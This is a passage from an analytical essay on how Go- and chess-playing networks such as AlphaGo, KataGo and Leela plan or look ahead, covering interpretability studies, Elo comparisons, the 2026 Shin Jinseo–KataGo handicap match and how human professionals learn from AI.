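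- Self-play supplies an opponent of exactly the right strength, who punishes every new weakness at once.

Mind Matters' *Why AI Chess Champs Are Not Taking Over the World* quotes the writer George Gilder's point that in chess and Go the map is the territory. AlphaGo's search tree contains real Go positions reached by the rules of the game, whereas a company's five-year plan contains guesses about customers, who may behave quite differently.

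Programs have overcome some of these obstacles, one of them before the article appeared. In January 2017 the poker program Libratus, which could not see its opponents' cards, finished $1.7 million ahead of four professionals after 20 days. The article says that AI could not yet beat top players at StarCraft II, a war game with hidden information and thousands of moves, but DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's top league in 2019. MuZero learned to plan in Atari video games without being given the rules. So hidden information and unknown rules are not barriers in themselves. But poker, StarCraft and Atari all have a score or a winner, and a program can play them as often as its owners can afford. These successes therefore don't resolve Domingos's doubt about tasks that can't be scored or restarted.

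François Chollet, then at Google, adds in the same article that "Humans are not very good at games." If so, beating the best human at Go is a lower bar than it sounds. He also thought that very simple, specialised tools could achieve a lot, so someone who sees AlphaGo's moves as calculation in a closed game can still expect a lot from the technology.

### Searching well and understanding

A more far-reaching objection is that AlphaGo finds the right moves without understanding them. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle argued that someone who follows a rulebook for answering messages in Chinese might give excellent answers without understanding a word, and that a computer running a program is in the same position. On this view, AlphaGo does not know that it is playing a game or what winning is.

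People have long reacted to game programs this way. According to Cardiff University's *Leave it to the Machines* (2023), Garry Kasparov at first suspected IBM of cheating in 1997, after Deep Blue played a move that looked human. He later said the machine was as intelligent as an alarm clock. The mathematician Steven Strogatz wrote that AlphaZero showed a "breed of intellect" new to humans. TechTalks' *The problem with anthropomorphizing artificial intelligence* (2019) objected to the conclusions he drew about AI in general. Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, told Quanta that there was a huge gulf between AI and the creative exploration of ideas, which happened mostly in the researchers' minds.

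The charge of treating a program as a person doesn't fit Yudkowsky well. Arbital recommends the time machine because it has no mind, so nobody will imagine pleading with it. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win, but Kraus explains that they mean only that it behaves that way, by defending its pieces, setting traps and winning. They describe such tenacity as a property of winning moves rather than of a mind.

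*If anyone builds it everyone dies review part 2* objects that people look back at the moves that won and only then read an intention into them. The objection is fair for move 37, whose admirers knew how the game ended, but it is weaker against a prediction made beforehand. Adler's review of the same book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the book's example that Stockfish will beat you at chess, though you can't say which moves it will play. Assuming that Stockfish will do whatever wins lets you predict the result before the first move, which you couldn't do from a list of the program's parts.

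Searle's argument can't be tested by looking at the moves, since a Go program would play the same ones with or without understanding. It becomes testable if understanding means having a concept that still works in unfamiliar cases. David Wu, KataGo's developer, gives an example in the discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. He suspects that KataGo's older networks learned a shortcut for counting the empty points next to a group of stones, one that works in more than 99.9% of games but fails when the group forms a large ring. A beginner who knows the definition can count the points around a ring correctly. If Wu is right, the networks had learned only a close approximation of the concept.

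### Where the readings part

The remaining disagreements are about look-ahead, where the programs' advantage comes from, how robust it is, and whether it needs a win signal. Each is partly about wording and partly about fact.

AlphaGo looks ahead, because it uses tree search. But people wrote the search procedure, and a sceptic can follow Dean's division of the work and say that the network inside it only recognises patterns. Whether reasoning has to happen inside the network to count is a matter of definition, though we don't usually deny that someone has reasoned because they used pen and paper. The network might also look ahead by itself. Dean mentions a suggestive result: without search, AlphaGo's imitation network won 11% of its games against Pachi, a program that does search, and the network improved by self-play won 85%. The improved network may have learned better patterns, or it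 may have learned to work out some of the coming moves internally. Win rates can't distinguish these explanations, so researchers have to examine the network's weights.

Some people also require a system to be general before they say it reasons. AlphaZero's method is fairly general, since it learned three games, but DeepMind trained a new network for each game, and a network trained on Go can't play chess. We can measure by experiment how general the method and the trained network are, but not which of them has to be general for the system to count as reasoning.

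In Go, having a better strategy is nearly the same as making fewer errors, although sceptics sometimes suggest that the programs do only the second. Every position has a correct result under perfect play, so a better strategy is one that throws away fewer won positions. Yudkowsky's own account, in which Lee slowly loses ground through small errors, fits both descriptions. Evidence can settle which errors people make and the programs avoid. The machine's advantage is mainly accurate calculation if humans lose most of their ground in sharp local fights, and strategic judgement if they lose it in quiet positions, where a move's value depends on the next hundred moves.

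Modern Descartes' *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* gives some support to the second reading. It describes AlphaGo's style as mostly human, except that the program could make huge trades accurately. Human players tended to judge a position by adding up the good and bad exchanges so far, while AlphaGo evaluated every board afresh. Ignoring how a position arose would be a real strategic advantage, but it requires no long plan.

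Evidence has moved the debate furthest on robustness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained opponents that beat KataGo more than 97% of the time without playing Go well, and human experts learned to use the same strategy. Those experts can predict the program's error, so KataGo was not efficient relative to them in those positions. In the earlier example, if the program blunders half the time in some recognisable type of position, a strong player's objection there is right about 95% of the time instead of 2%. Yudkowsky's advice to distrust human judgment of the program's moves is sound for ordinary positions, but it fails where someone has found a systematic flaw.

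Whether such a program is still "superhuman" depends mostly on how the word is defined. In the discussion where Wu gave his explanation, one participant calls the defeated version of KataGo strongly superhuman, except against someone who knows its weakness. The discussion's title is a claim that no Go program is superhuman. Both sides accept the same match results, but the participant is describing average strength, while the title refers to the worst case.

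The two camps' expectations differ most for goals without a win signal. Yudkowsky expects a domain that is richer than Go, and whose rules people don't fully know, to leave more room for solutions that no human would recognise. Domingos doubts that the methods will readily get that far. These views are compatible, because Yudkowsky's is about what a more capable system could do and Domingos's is about how anyone would train it. Yudkowsky's standard example of such a system is an imaginary machine that makes as many paperclips as possible, and paperclips are easy to count. For a goal like running a company well, people would first have to agree on what counts as a win. Until they do, a system has no win to train on, and saying that it chose "the move that leads to a win" doesn't explain its decision.

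## Whether the networks look ahead

Researchers can test how much of AlphaGo's foresight comes from its search by switching the search off and having the network play the move it gives the highest probability.

### Playing with the search switched off

Silver and colleagues ran this test on AlphaGo Zero by entering its network, without search, in a tournament against full programs that had five seconds for each move. The network alone got an Elo rating of 3,055, while AlphaGo Zero with search got 5,185. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 2,130 points below its opponent would win about one game in 200,000.

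The bare network was still a strong player. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which ran its search on 176 graphics processors, was rated 3,144 in the same tournament. The bare network was rated only 89 points lower, so the rating formula predicts that it would win about 37% of games between the two.

These ratings don't separate the network's contribution to AlphaGo Zero's foresight from the search's. The search relies on the network throughout, and the network learned from the moves the search chose in 29 million games of self-play, so some of the network's strength comes from searches run during training.

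Search makes a large difference in chess too. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero with and without search in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports the same comparison for a small system that runs on a single consumer graphics card.

| Program | Network alone | With search | Search per move | Gap |
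|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 5 seconds | 2,130 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470 | 400 simulations | 693 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,858 | 400 simulations | 566 |
| Small self-play system (chess) | 1,658 | 3,251 | 100,000 simulations | 1,593 |

The three studies use different rating scales, and the programs searched for different amounts of time, so the table doesn't show that search matters more in Go than in chess. Extra search also brings diminishing returns. In the small system, going from 10,000 to 100,000 simulations added only 137 points.

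### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues also tested how well a network could play without search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish, which does search, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, producing about 15 billion estimates. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict these estimates, and had it play the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

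The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which the paper calls grandmaster level. In a tournament against other programs, it was rated 2,299, while the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data was rated 2,711. The network had learned to approximate a searching program well, but not perfectly.

Searchless play has improved since. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a Leela network that was rated 2,374 in a similar tournament, with ratings anchored to the earlier network's 2,299. The Leela network evaluates the board once per move and needs less than a fiftieth of the earlier network's computation. Its rating rises to 2,466 when it instead evaluates the position after each legal move.

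"Grandmaster level" probably overstates how well these networks play. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the term in *Beyond Search-Imitation* because the evidence for it comes from fast online games and games between programs. Online ratings run well above tournament ratings for players of the same strength, and nobody has tested the networks at slow time controls, which would settle the matter.

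A network can play strong chess without searching during the game. Ruoss and colleagues argue that it can't do this from memory, because almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. But rules of thumb work in new positions too, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the network looks ahead.

### The heuristics hypothesis

The main alternative to the look-ahead explanation is that the network is a huge collection of heuristics, each tied to certain features of the current position. One heuristic might favour any knight move that attacks two pieces at once. With enough of these heuristics and a good way to combine them, a network could play well without representing any future move.

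There is a serious possibility that the networks choose moves using many heuristics instead of looking ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research suggesting that networks of this type tend to add together the results of many short computations. Other researchers have found language models doing arithmetic with a set of heuristics instead of a general method.

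Researchers can test whether a network looks ahead by using a position where White can give up a knight so that White's rook can then deliver checkmate. A network that looks ahead must hold information about the rook move before the knight moves. If researchers destroy that information, the network should stop favoring the knight move. A small change to the board that prevents the checkmate should have the same effect, even if the position still looks much the same. A network that favors the knight move only because of how the position looks should be far less sensitive to either change.

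The distinction is less clear for very detailed heuristics. A rule that recognises this exact combination of knight and rook in a sense contains the future rook move. But it wouldn't help with a different combination, so it also matters whether the network uses the same mechanism in many positions and at different distances into the future.

### A square that matters two turns early

Jenner and colleagues looked for these signs in a Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million weights, with the search switched off. The network keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares and updates it at every layer, so researchers can look up what the network has stored on a particular square.

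The researchers began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They discarded the puzzles that the full Leela network got wrong, and also those that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, since simple rules might be enough to solve the easier ones. About 22,500 were left. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White moves a rook to h4, giving checkmate.

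The researchers' main method is activation patching. They run the network on the puzzle and on an altered version, with a piece added, removed or shifted. Then they rerun the original puzzle, but overwrite the activations of one square at one layer with those from the altered version. If the winning move loses probability, that square held information the network was using. They chose alterations that changed the full network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network, to target whatever the full network does that the weaker one can't.

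They measured the effect in log odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the winning move. In layer 10, overwriting the square where the follow-up move will land (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. The altered square and the square where the first move lands naturally matter a lot too. Of the remaining 61 squares, the one with the largest effect in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 37%.

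Jenner and colleagues then looked for how this information reaches the decision. Transformers pass information between squares through components called attention heads, and this network has 360 of them. One head often carries information from the follow-up's landing square to the first move's. Setting that connection to zero, one number out of about 1.5 million, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Other heads connect squares according to how a particular piece moves. Blocking these so that the network could not register what the follow-up piece would do from its new square reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions.

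Finally, they trained a probe, a small model that reads a fact from the activations. For each square *y*, it computes

score(*y*) = *h*(*y*)ᵀ *A* *h*(*t*)

where *h*(*y*) is the list of activations on *y*, *t* is the square where the first move lands, and *A* is a grid of numbers fitted to examples. The square with the highest score is the probe's guess for where the follow-up will land. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

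The probe would be weak evidence by itself, because a pattern that suggests the knight move might also suggest the rook move. Patching and blocking are better evidence, since they change what the network plays. But the puzzles were selected as positions where simple rules probably fail and the network succeeds, so the results show that this network sometimes looks ahead but are little guide to how often it does so in an ordinary game. The selection also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the originals, and the effects were weaker in the rest.

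### Longer lines and second options

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to longer puzzles. Jenner and colleagues had studied the move on turn three, counting each player's turn separately. Cruz found effects from the player's move on turn five and weaker ones from turn seven. A probe for the turn-seven square had low accuracy, but it was still more accurate than on a random network.

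The mechanism also varies with the type of puzzle. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the player has just moved. In the two sets of three-turn puzzles where the reply lands elsewhere, Cruz found no head with a strong effect. One head matters more when checkmate is coming and another when it isn't. This looks more like a set of specialised mechanisms than a search that treats every position alike. But the first head seems to respond to the same pattern of captures on turns one to three, three to five or five to seven, so the network doesn't need a separate rule for each distance.

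Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two good first moves, to which the network gave roughly equal probabilities. Overwriting the square of the follow-up move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line, as one would expect if it weighs the two moves by what comes later. Jenner and colleagues had followed only one line per puzzle and had not tested for such comparisons. Cruz still says the experiments can't definitively distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

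### When the network finds the answer and plays something else

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) shows that a network can look ahead and still choose a move that does not result from that lookahead.

Another study used a technique called the logit lens on the same network that Jenner and colleagues studied. The network's last step turns activations into move probabilities. The logit lens applies that step to the activations after an earlier layer, to show which move the network would play if it stopped there. The network's playing strength is rated about 1,000 if it stops after seven of its 15 layers, 1,670 after 14 layers, and 2,268 after all 15.

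In many puzzles, a middle layer ranks the winning move first, but the final layer ranks another move higher. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". Using much the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. Nearly half of the forgotten solutions end in checkmate, and 87% involve a sacrifice. In 68% of these puzzles, the network plays a quiet move instead. Yet in 97% of cases, its own value estimate rates the position after the winning move as better than the position after the move it chose.

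The look-ahead itself seems to work in these puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching, blocking and probing, they saw the same pattern with somewhat smaller effects. A probe found the follow-up move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones.

The researchers suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the answer. Early and middle layers favour moves that threaten the opponent, while late layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. To test this, they added a fixed adjustment to the activations of a late layer, which reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously missed and missed 129 that it had previously solved.

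This is good evidence that the preference for safety plays a part, but besides bringing back lost answers, the adjustment also solved 34% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles tend to reward bold moves, so a bolder network will do better on them whatever the reason for its mistakes. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a Leela network on puzzles alone, it became much better at tactics but lost about 260 Elo points in ordinary games, where a preference for safety may well be right most of the time.

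Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether Leela's network had been trained to choose the wrong move. They ran the search from Leela's training on the forgotten puzzles, and on average it gave 93% of its visits to the winning move. So the mistake comes from the network, and the full program corrects it if it has enough time to search. Search therefore helps in part by recovering good moves that the network has found and then ranked too low. Miłosz and colleagues saw something similar in a newer Leela network, which ranked the winning move second in 71% of the puzzles it failed.

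It is risky to infer a network's reasoning from its moves. A network may calculate correctly and still play a bad move, and even a network known to look ahead may choose a good move more because of a preference that happens to suit the position than because of any look-ahead.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from another Leela network. In one position, White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave to a pawn capture. Removing White's pawn from g2, which has nothing to do with the checkmate, raised the probability of the winning move to 91.7%. A search one move deep would have found the checkmate with or without that pawn.

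That looks like a heuristic misfiring, but the network's choice also depended on relevant facts about the position. When Lin and colleagues altered its activations as if a black rook defended h7, the probability of the queen move fell to 9.3%. They found signs of look-ahead in other positions. The internal features that mattered most for the network's top two moves in each position overlapped by only 7% on average. The network seems to process its candidate moves in parallel and largely separately, whereas a tree search goes through one line at a time.

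### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

The Leela networks were trained on games played by a search algorithm, so they may have learned to look ahead by imitating it. Networks that play Sokoban are a useful comparison because they had no search algorithm to imitate.

In Sokoban, the player moves around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network in these studies has three layers, runs through them three times before each step, and keeps a memory from one step to the next. In training, it received rewards for placing boxes and finishing the puzzle, and a small penalty for every step. It got no description of the rules.

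In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count a network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes to read from the network's activations which way a box would next leave each square. These directions joined up into routes from boxes to targets. Over successive steps, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network replaced routes that turned out to be blocked. The researchers could steer the network towards a different plan by changing its activations.

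In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy. The network often walks in circles at the start of a puzzle. Its plan changes 60% faster while it does this, so the circling seems to give it extra time to compute before it makes a push it can't undo. Giving it six extra rounds of computation at the start raised its success rate by 4.7%.

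A network can have a plan without searching for one. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several plans, predicting how each would turn out and choosing the best. In 2024 they found no sign of search, though they reported low confidence in that conclusion.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later found the mechanism, which they describe in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). Parts of the network's memory act as maps of the board, one or more for each direction. A high number on a square means that a box there will go in that map's direction. The network's weights extend each route by a square or so at a time. A wall produces negative numbers, which spread back along the route and erase it. If there are two routes for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other. So the network compares alternatives locally, one square at a time, and never scores a whole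 plan.

Erasing the stored contents of these maps cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for erasing the rest of the memory. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same mechanism in four other separately trained networks. When they made the route-extending weights 1.4 times as strong, the network then solved a puzzle on a 40-by-40 grid, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 grids. This suggests that it doesn't rely on rules tied to particular positions. Extending a route by one square is a very simple rule, but repeating it many times, with a way to cancel bad routes, amounts to planning ahead.

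### From seven turns to a hundred moves

None of these studies shows a network planning dozens of moves ahead against an opponent. The 50 steps in Sokoban come closest, but Sokoban has no opponent, and pushing a box across the room takes several of those steps. In chess, the evidence fades out around turn seven, far short of the hundred or so moves that Hassabis describes for move 37.

These studies also don't show that Go networks use the same mechanisms. AlphaGo Zero's network has no attention heads, so the tests on Leela Chess Zero's attention heads can't be repeated directly on it. A 2023 study by Haoxing Du, one of the few attempts to look inside a Go network, examined how the open-source program Leela Zero reads ladders, which are sequences of forced captures that can run across the whole board. Sandmann and colleagues note that the study used the logit lens only to measure how much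 the layers' outputs differ.

Ladders offer a hint about what is hard for Go networks. Human beginners learn them early, because each move is forced and the player only has to follow the sequence to the end. Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training, long after it had learned subtler ideas. This delay would be expected if the network were better at judging positions than at following long sequences, but the timing alone doesn't prove that it is.

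Move 37 would be hard to study with the methods that worked on Leela. Patching needs a known follow-up on a known square, which a chess puzzle provides because it has a single correct solution, but Move 37 has no single correct continuation. KataGo's network favours the move even before any search. This could be due to look-ahead of the kind found in Leela, or to a general judgement, learned from millions of finished games, that a stone in such a place tends to help, without information about which later moves will make use of it. The second explanation seems more likely for benefits that arrive a hundred moves later, and would count as strategic reasoning in the broad sense but not as look-ahead.

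## How far the play exceeds human play, and what people can learn from it

Match results and ratings measure how well the programs play, regardless of how their networks work. The AlphaGo Zero paper rated four versions of AlphaGo on the same Elo scale.

| Version | Rating | Results |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | beat Fan Hui 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | won 60 online games in a row against professionals |
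| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 and AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

A smaller AlphaGo Zero achieved the 100–0 result after three days of training, while a larger one achieved the rating and the 89–11 result after 40 days.

### What a rating lead is worth

The ratings predict results well between versions of similar strength. AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 points above Master, which implies it would win 87% of their games, and it won 89 out of 100. The ratings are much less reliable over larger gaps. A player with a 97% chance of winning each game wins a hundred in a row about one time in twenty, so a 100–0 score is consistent with almost any lead above 600 points.

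The link between these ratings and human strength is even weaker. DeepMind included the five games against Fan Hui and the five against Lee in the calculation because the ratings would otherwise have been unrealistically high. The paper calls this self-play bias. A program can beat a slightly weaker version of itself nearly every time without doing much better than that version against other opponents. Lee's one win in five games puts him about 240 points below AlphaGo Lee, but five games are too few to determine the gap to within several hundred points.

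The same gaps look smaller when measured in handicap stones. If Silver's three-stone estimate from Wuzhen was right, the 1,119 rating points between Master and AlphaGo Lee come to about 370 points a stone, and AlphaGo Zero's further 327 points would be worth less than one stone. A small advantage on the board can become a huge one in the ratings because players at this level lose so little through mistakes that a slight edge decides almost every game.

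The best early evidence of how Master compared with human players came from its online games. 羊城晚报 reports that it played 60 without a loss. By the same calculation as before, 60 straight wins suggest a lead of at least 500 points over a typical opponent, but these were fast games, which favour the machine.

### A network that predicted people better and played worse

DeepMind also tested whether learning from human games limited the program. It trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on games from the internet Go server, then compared it with the network trained only through self-play.

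On a set of professional games, the network trained on human games picked the professional's move 54.3% of the time, and the self-trained network did so 49.0% of the time. Yet when both networks guided the same search, the self-trained player overtook the other within its first 24 hours of training. The self-trained network also predicted the winners of the professional games more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207.

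DeepMind suggested that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy qualitatively different from human play. But the two seem to overlap a lot. Its network had never seen a human game, yet it chose the professional's move 49% of the time, out of some 250 legal moves. It also rediscovered many standard corner sequences, and later came to prefer variations that people hadn't known. The human-trained network's poor performance is less surprising than it sounds, because that network had learned to copy amateurs, including their mistakes.

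### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jinseo played three games against KataGo in Seoul, the most careful test so far of the gap between human and machine play. Shin won 2–1 with two handicap stones.

The organisers restricted KataGo in other ways too. Shin had five hours a game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move on four RTX 3090s, consumer graphics cards from 2020, and could not compute while Shin was thinking. KataGo also got only half a point for moving second, instead of the usual 7.5. In an interview with Lantz, the American Go teacher Nate Morse puts the total handicap at 18 to 18.5 points.

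Shin lost the first game, on 17 July. According to 羊城晚报, he had never beaten a program with two stones in practice, and had needed three to have a chance. KataGo's move 3 approached a corner from unusually far away, and Shin said afterwards that his preparation had become useless within two moves. He thought of asking for a restart. He avoided fights and made no clear mistake in the opening, but his lead shrank. At move 90 he made a slightly wrong push. KataGo exploited it at once, and Shin had to try to kill a group of white stones in the centre, but failed. He resigned after 245 moves, according to 이 (2026), in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*. The rules allowed him to resign only if he was at least 30 points behind or had lost a large group.

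Two days later Shin chose a very long corner sequence known as the "flying dagger". It fills a lot of the board, which leaves less room for a stronger player to catch up. Strong players still make mistakes in it because it is so complicated, but Shin had memorised the correct moves from KataGo's own analysis. KataGo has no information about who its opponent is or what they have studied. It counterattacked in the middle game, and Shin thought for a while that he was losing, but he defended accurately and won by 4.5 points. The game took 290 moves according to 천's *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (2026), or 299 according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

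The deciding game, on 21 July, was the quietest. KataGo tried a different opening and Shin answered it solidly. He won by 11.5 points after 221 moves, and said later that he had felt sure of the result before move 100. 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) credits the win to his strategy of avoiding fights and playing for territory.

Some of the coverage made this sound like a reversal of 2016. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* leaves the handicap out of its headline and opens by calling Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. Other people had already beaten it without a handicap by exploiting a blind spot. Shin was the first to beat it in an official game, and he had two extra stones, a handicap he had chosen himself. In an interview the next day with 김 (2026), *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신”*, he said he didn't think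 he had won, and that an even game was still too hard for a human playing at their best.

### How large the gap is

信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), citing the Yonhap news agency, reports that Shin started the third game with an 18.5-point lead and a 99% chance of winning. That percentage holds only if both sides play equally well from then on. Morse says that when the program FineArt gives professionals the same two-stone handicap in online games, it wins about 90% of them, and slightly fewer against the very best players. The difference between 99% and the professionals' actual win rate of roughly 10% shows how much ground they lose after the opening position.

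Those online games allow one minute a move, while Shin had hours. If his chance of winning each game had been only 10%, his chance of winning at least two of the three would have been about 3%, and at 15% it would have been 6%. So the slower games, his preparation and the limits on KataGo probably helped him a lot. But three games are too few to show whether his real chance in each was 30% or 60%.

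The margins are more informative. Shin started the third game 18.5 points ahead and finished 11.5 ahead, so he lost 7 points to KataGo over about 110 of his own moves. In the second game he lost 14 points over about 145 moves. Both losses average less than a tenth of a point per move. Morse notes that, by this reasoning, a player who loses only 7 points could have kept the game close by moving first with no compensation for White, but he calls that absurd and doesn't really believe it.

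He is right to doubt it. A player who is 18 points ahead can give up a point or two to keep the game simple, and Shin did his best to keep it simple. In an even game he would have no lead to protect and would sooner or later have to fight. Even with the lead he had in the first game, his advantage disappeared after one inaccurate push.

KataGo may also have been playing below its best for a handicap game. It has a handicap mode, based on training games in which one side could search more than the other, that plays aggressive moves a weaker opponent is likely to answer wrongly. Morse says that some of these features were turned down, though he first took the strange move 3 as a sign that the mode was on. He also says that the sponsors plan to switch the mode on next year and let KataGo search during its opponent's turns. If Shin wins again under those conditions, the case for a gap of two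 stones or less will be much stronger. For now, two stones is a fair estimate for slow games against a restricted KataGo, and the gap to an unrestricted one is probably larger.

### Judgement or fewer mistakes

Morse thinks Shin read better than KataGo in all three games of their match. In Go, reading means working out a sequence of moves in one's head. KataGo's advantage, in his view, was in judging the positions at the end of those sequences. For example, Shin might see three ways to continue, leading to wins by 9, 8 and 7 points, and have no reliable way to tell which was which.

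A player who picks at random among those three options loses one point on average. Twenty such choices use up the whole two-stone handicap, though none of them would look like a blunder to someone watching. Here too, better judgement amounts to making fewer small errors.

Shin had made a similar comment years before. In January 2019, aged 18, he lost to HanDol, a Korean program, and Aju News quotes him as saying there was "a big difference in judgment".

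The first game fits Morse's view less neatly. Shin lost it in a fight, and 羊城晚报 describes rescuing weak groups as the thing AI does best. Morse also says that a human who starts a fight with the AI has already lost. If Shin reads better, it is odd that his best plan was to avoid the positions where reading matters most. One possible explanation is that a big fight also takes judgement, because the player has to decide which stones to give up and when to play elsewhere. Human opponents also tend to assume that a program has an answer ready when it leaves a weak group undefended, so they play more timidly than the position requires.

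Professional Go players' moves improved after strong Go programs became available. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, by Choi, Kang and colleagues, used a Go program to assess 749,190 moves that professionals made before and after that change. The professionals came to make fewer and smaller errors, and they improved most early in the game, when the consequences of a move are most uncertain.

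This suggests that professionals had been losing a lot of ground in the opening, which supports the case for judgement. But it measures what people managed to learn, and openings are the easiest part of the game to learn because the same positions recur. A weakness in the middle game could be just as large and show less improvement. Measuring errors by the drop in a program's estimated chance of winning also distorts the comparison, because the same two-point mistake lowers that chance far more in a close game than in a lopsided one.

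### Better moves, or better memory

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023) is the largest study of what professionals have learned. Minkyu Shin, a marketing researcher at City University of Hong Kong, published it with Kim and colleagues. They analyzed 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a superhuman program estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have chosen. The smaller the difference, the better the human's decision. They also recorded which moves were novel, meaning that no one had played them in any earlier game on record.

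Human players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. Novel moves became more common and became associated with better decisions. In *Unleashing human potential*, Minkyu Shin writes that AI can prompt people to break away from traditional strategies.

A less flattering explanation is that professionals now memorise what the programs play. Suppose KataGo recommends an opening move that no human has ever tried. The first professional to copy it makes a move that is both novel and excellent by the program's standard, without exploring anything. Choi and colleagues' results fit this explanation quite well, since the improvement was largest early in the game and professionals came to agree more often with the program's suggestions. Shin Jinseo's memorised corner in the second game is the kind of play that would raise both of Minkyu Shin's measures.

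Memory can't be the whole explanation. No two games stay the same for long, and Shin Jinseo's memorised moves ran out well before KataGo's counterattack. Morse says players took a more general lesson from AI than the copying of patterns that people had expected. They learned that any standard sequence can be worth abandoning halfway if something elsewhere on the board has become more urgent. A player can use that idea in a position no program has analysed. Researchers can separate the effects of memory from those of general lessons by looking at moves played after a game has left all known openings, and at good moves that differ from the program's choice, whereas an average over all moves mixes the two effects.

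Rating human moves with a program also favours players whose style is like the program's. The rating is still useful when the program is much stronger than the players, but part of the rise could be a change of style. Results between humans can't show whether play has improved either, because if everyone improves together, everyone wins as often as before. Games against programs are a more independent check, and Shin Jinseo's two wins are encouraging, but we don't know how a top player from 2015 would have done with two stones against the same KataGo.

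He is an extreme case of learning from AI. 羊城晚报 reports that he spends more than ten hours a day with it, and that his moves match its recommendations 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5%. The newspaper doesn't explain how it counts a match, so the comparison is more informative than either number alone. Even he departs from the AI's recommendations most of the time, although many of those moves are probably about as good.

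### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A player who studies a program's moves has to guess the ideas behind them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract chess ideas directly from AlphaZero's network.

Their method starts with positions in which AlphaZero's search clearly prefers one line of play to another. The researchers record the network's activations along the good line, *z*⁺, and along the worse one, *z*⁻. They then look for a list of numbers *v* such that

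*v* · *z*⁺ > *v* · *z*⁻

for as many of the pairs as possible, while keeping most of the entries in *v* at zero. Such a *v* is a candidate concept, a direction inside the network that separates the plans AlphaZero likes from the ones it rejects. The positions that score highest on it serve as examples.

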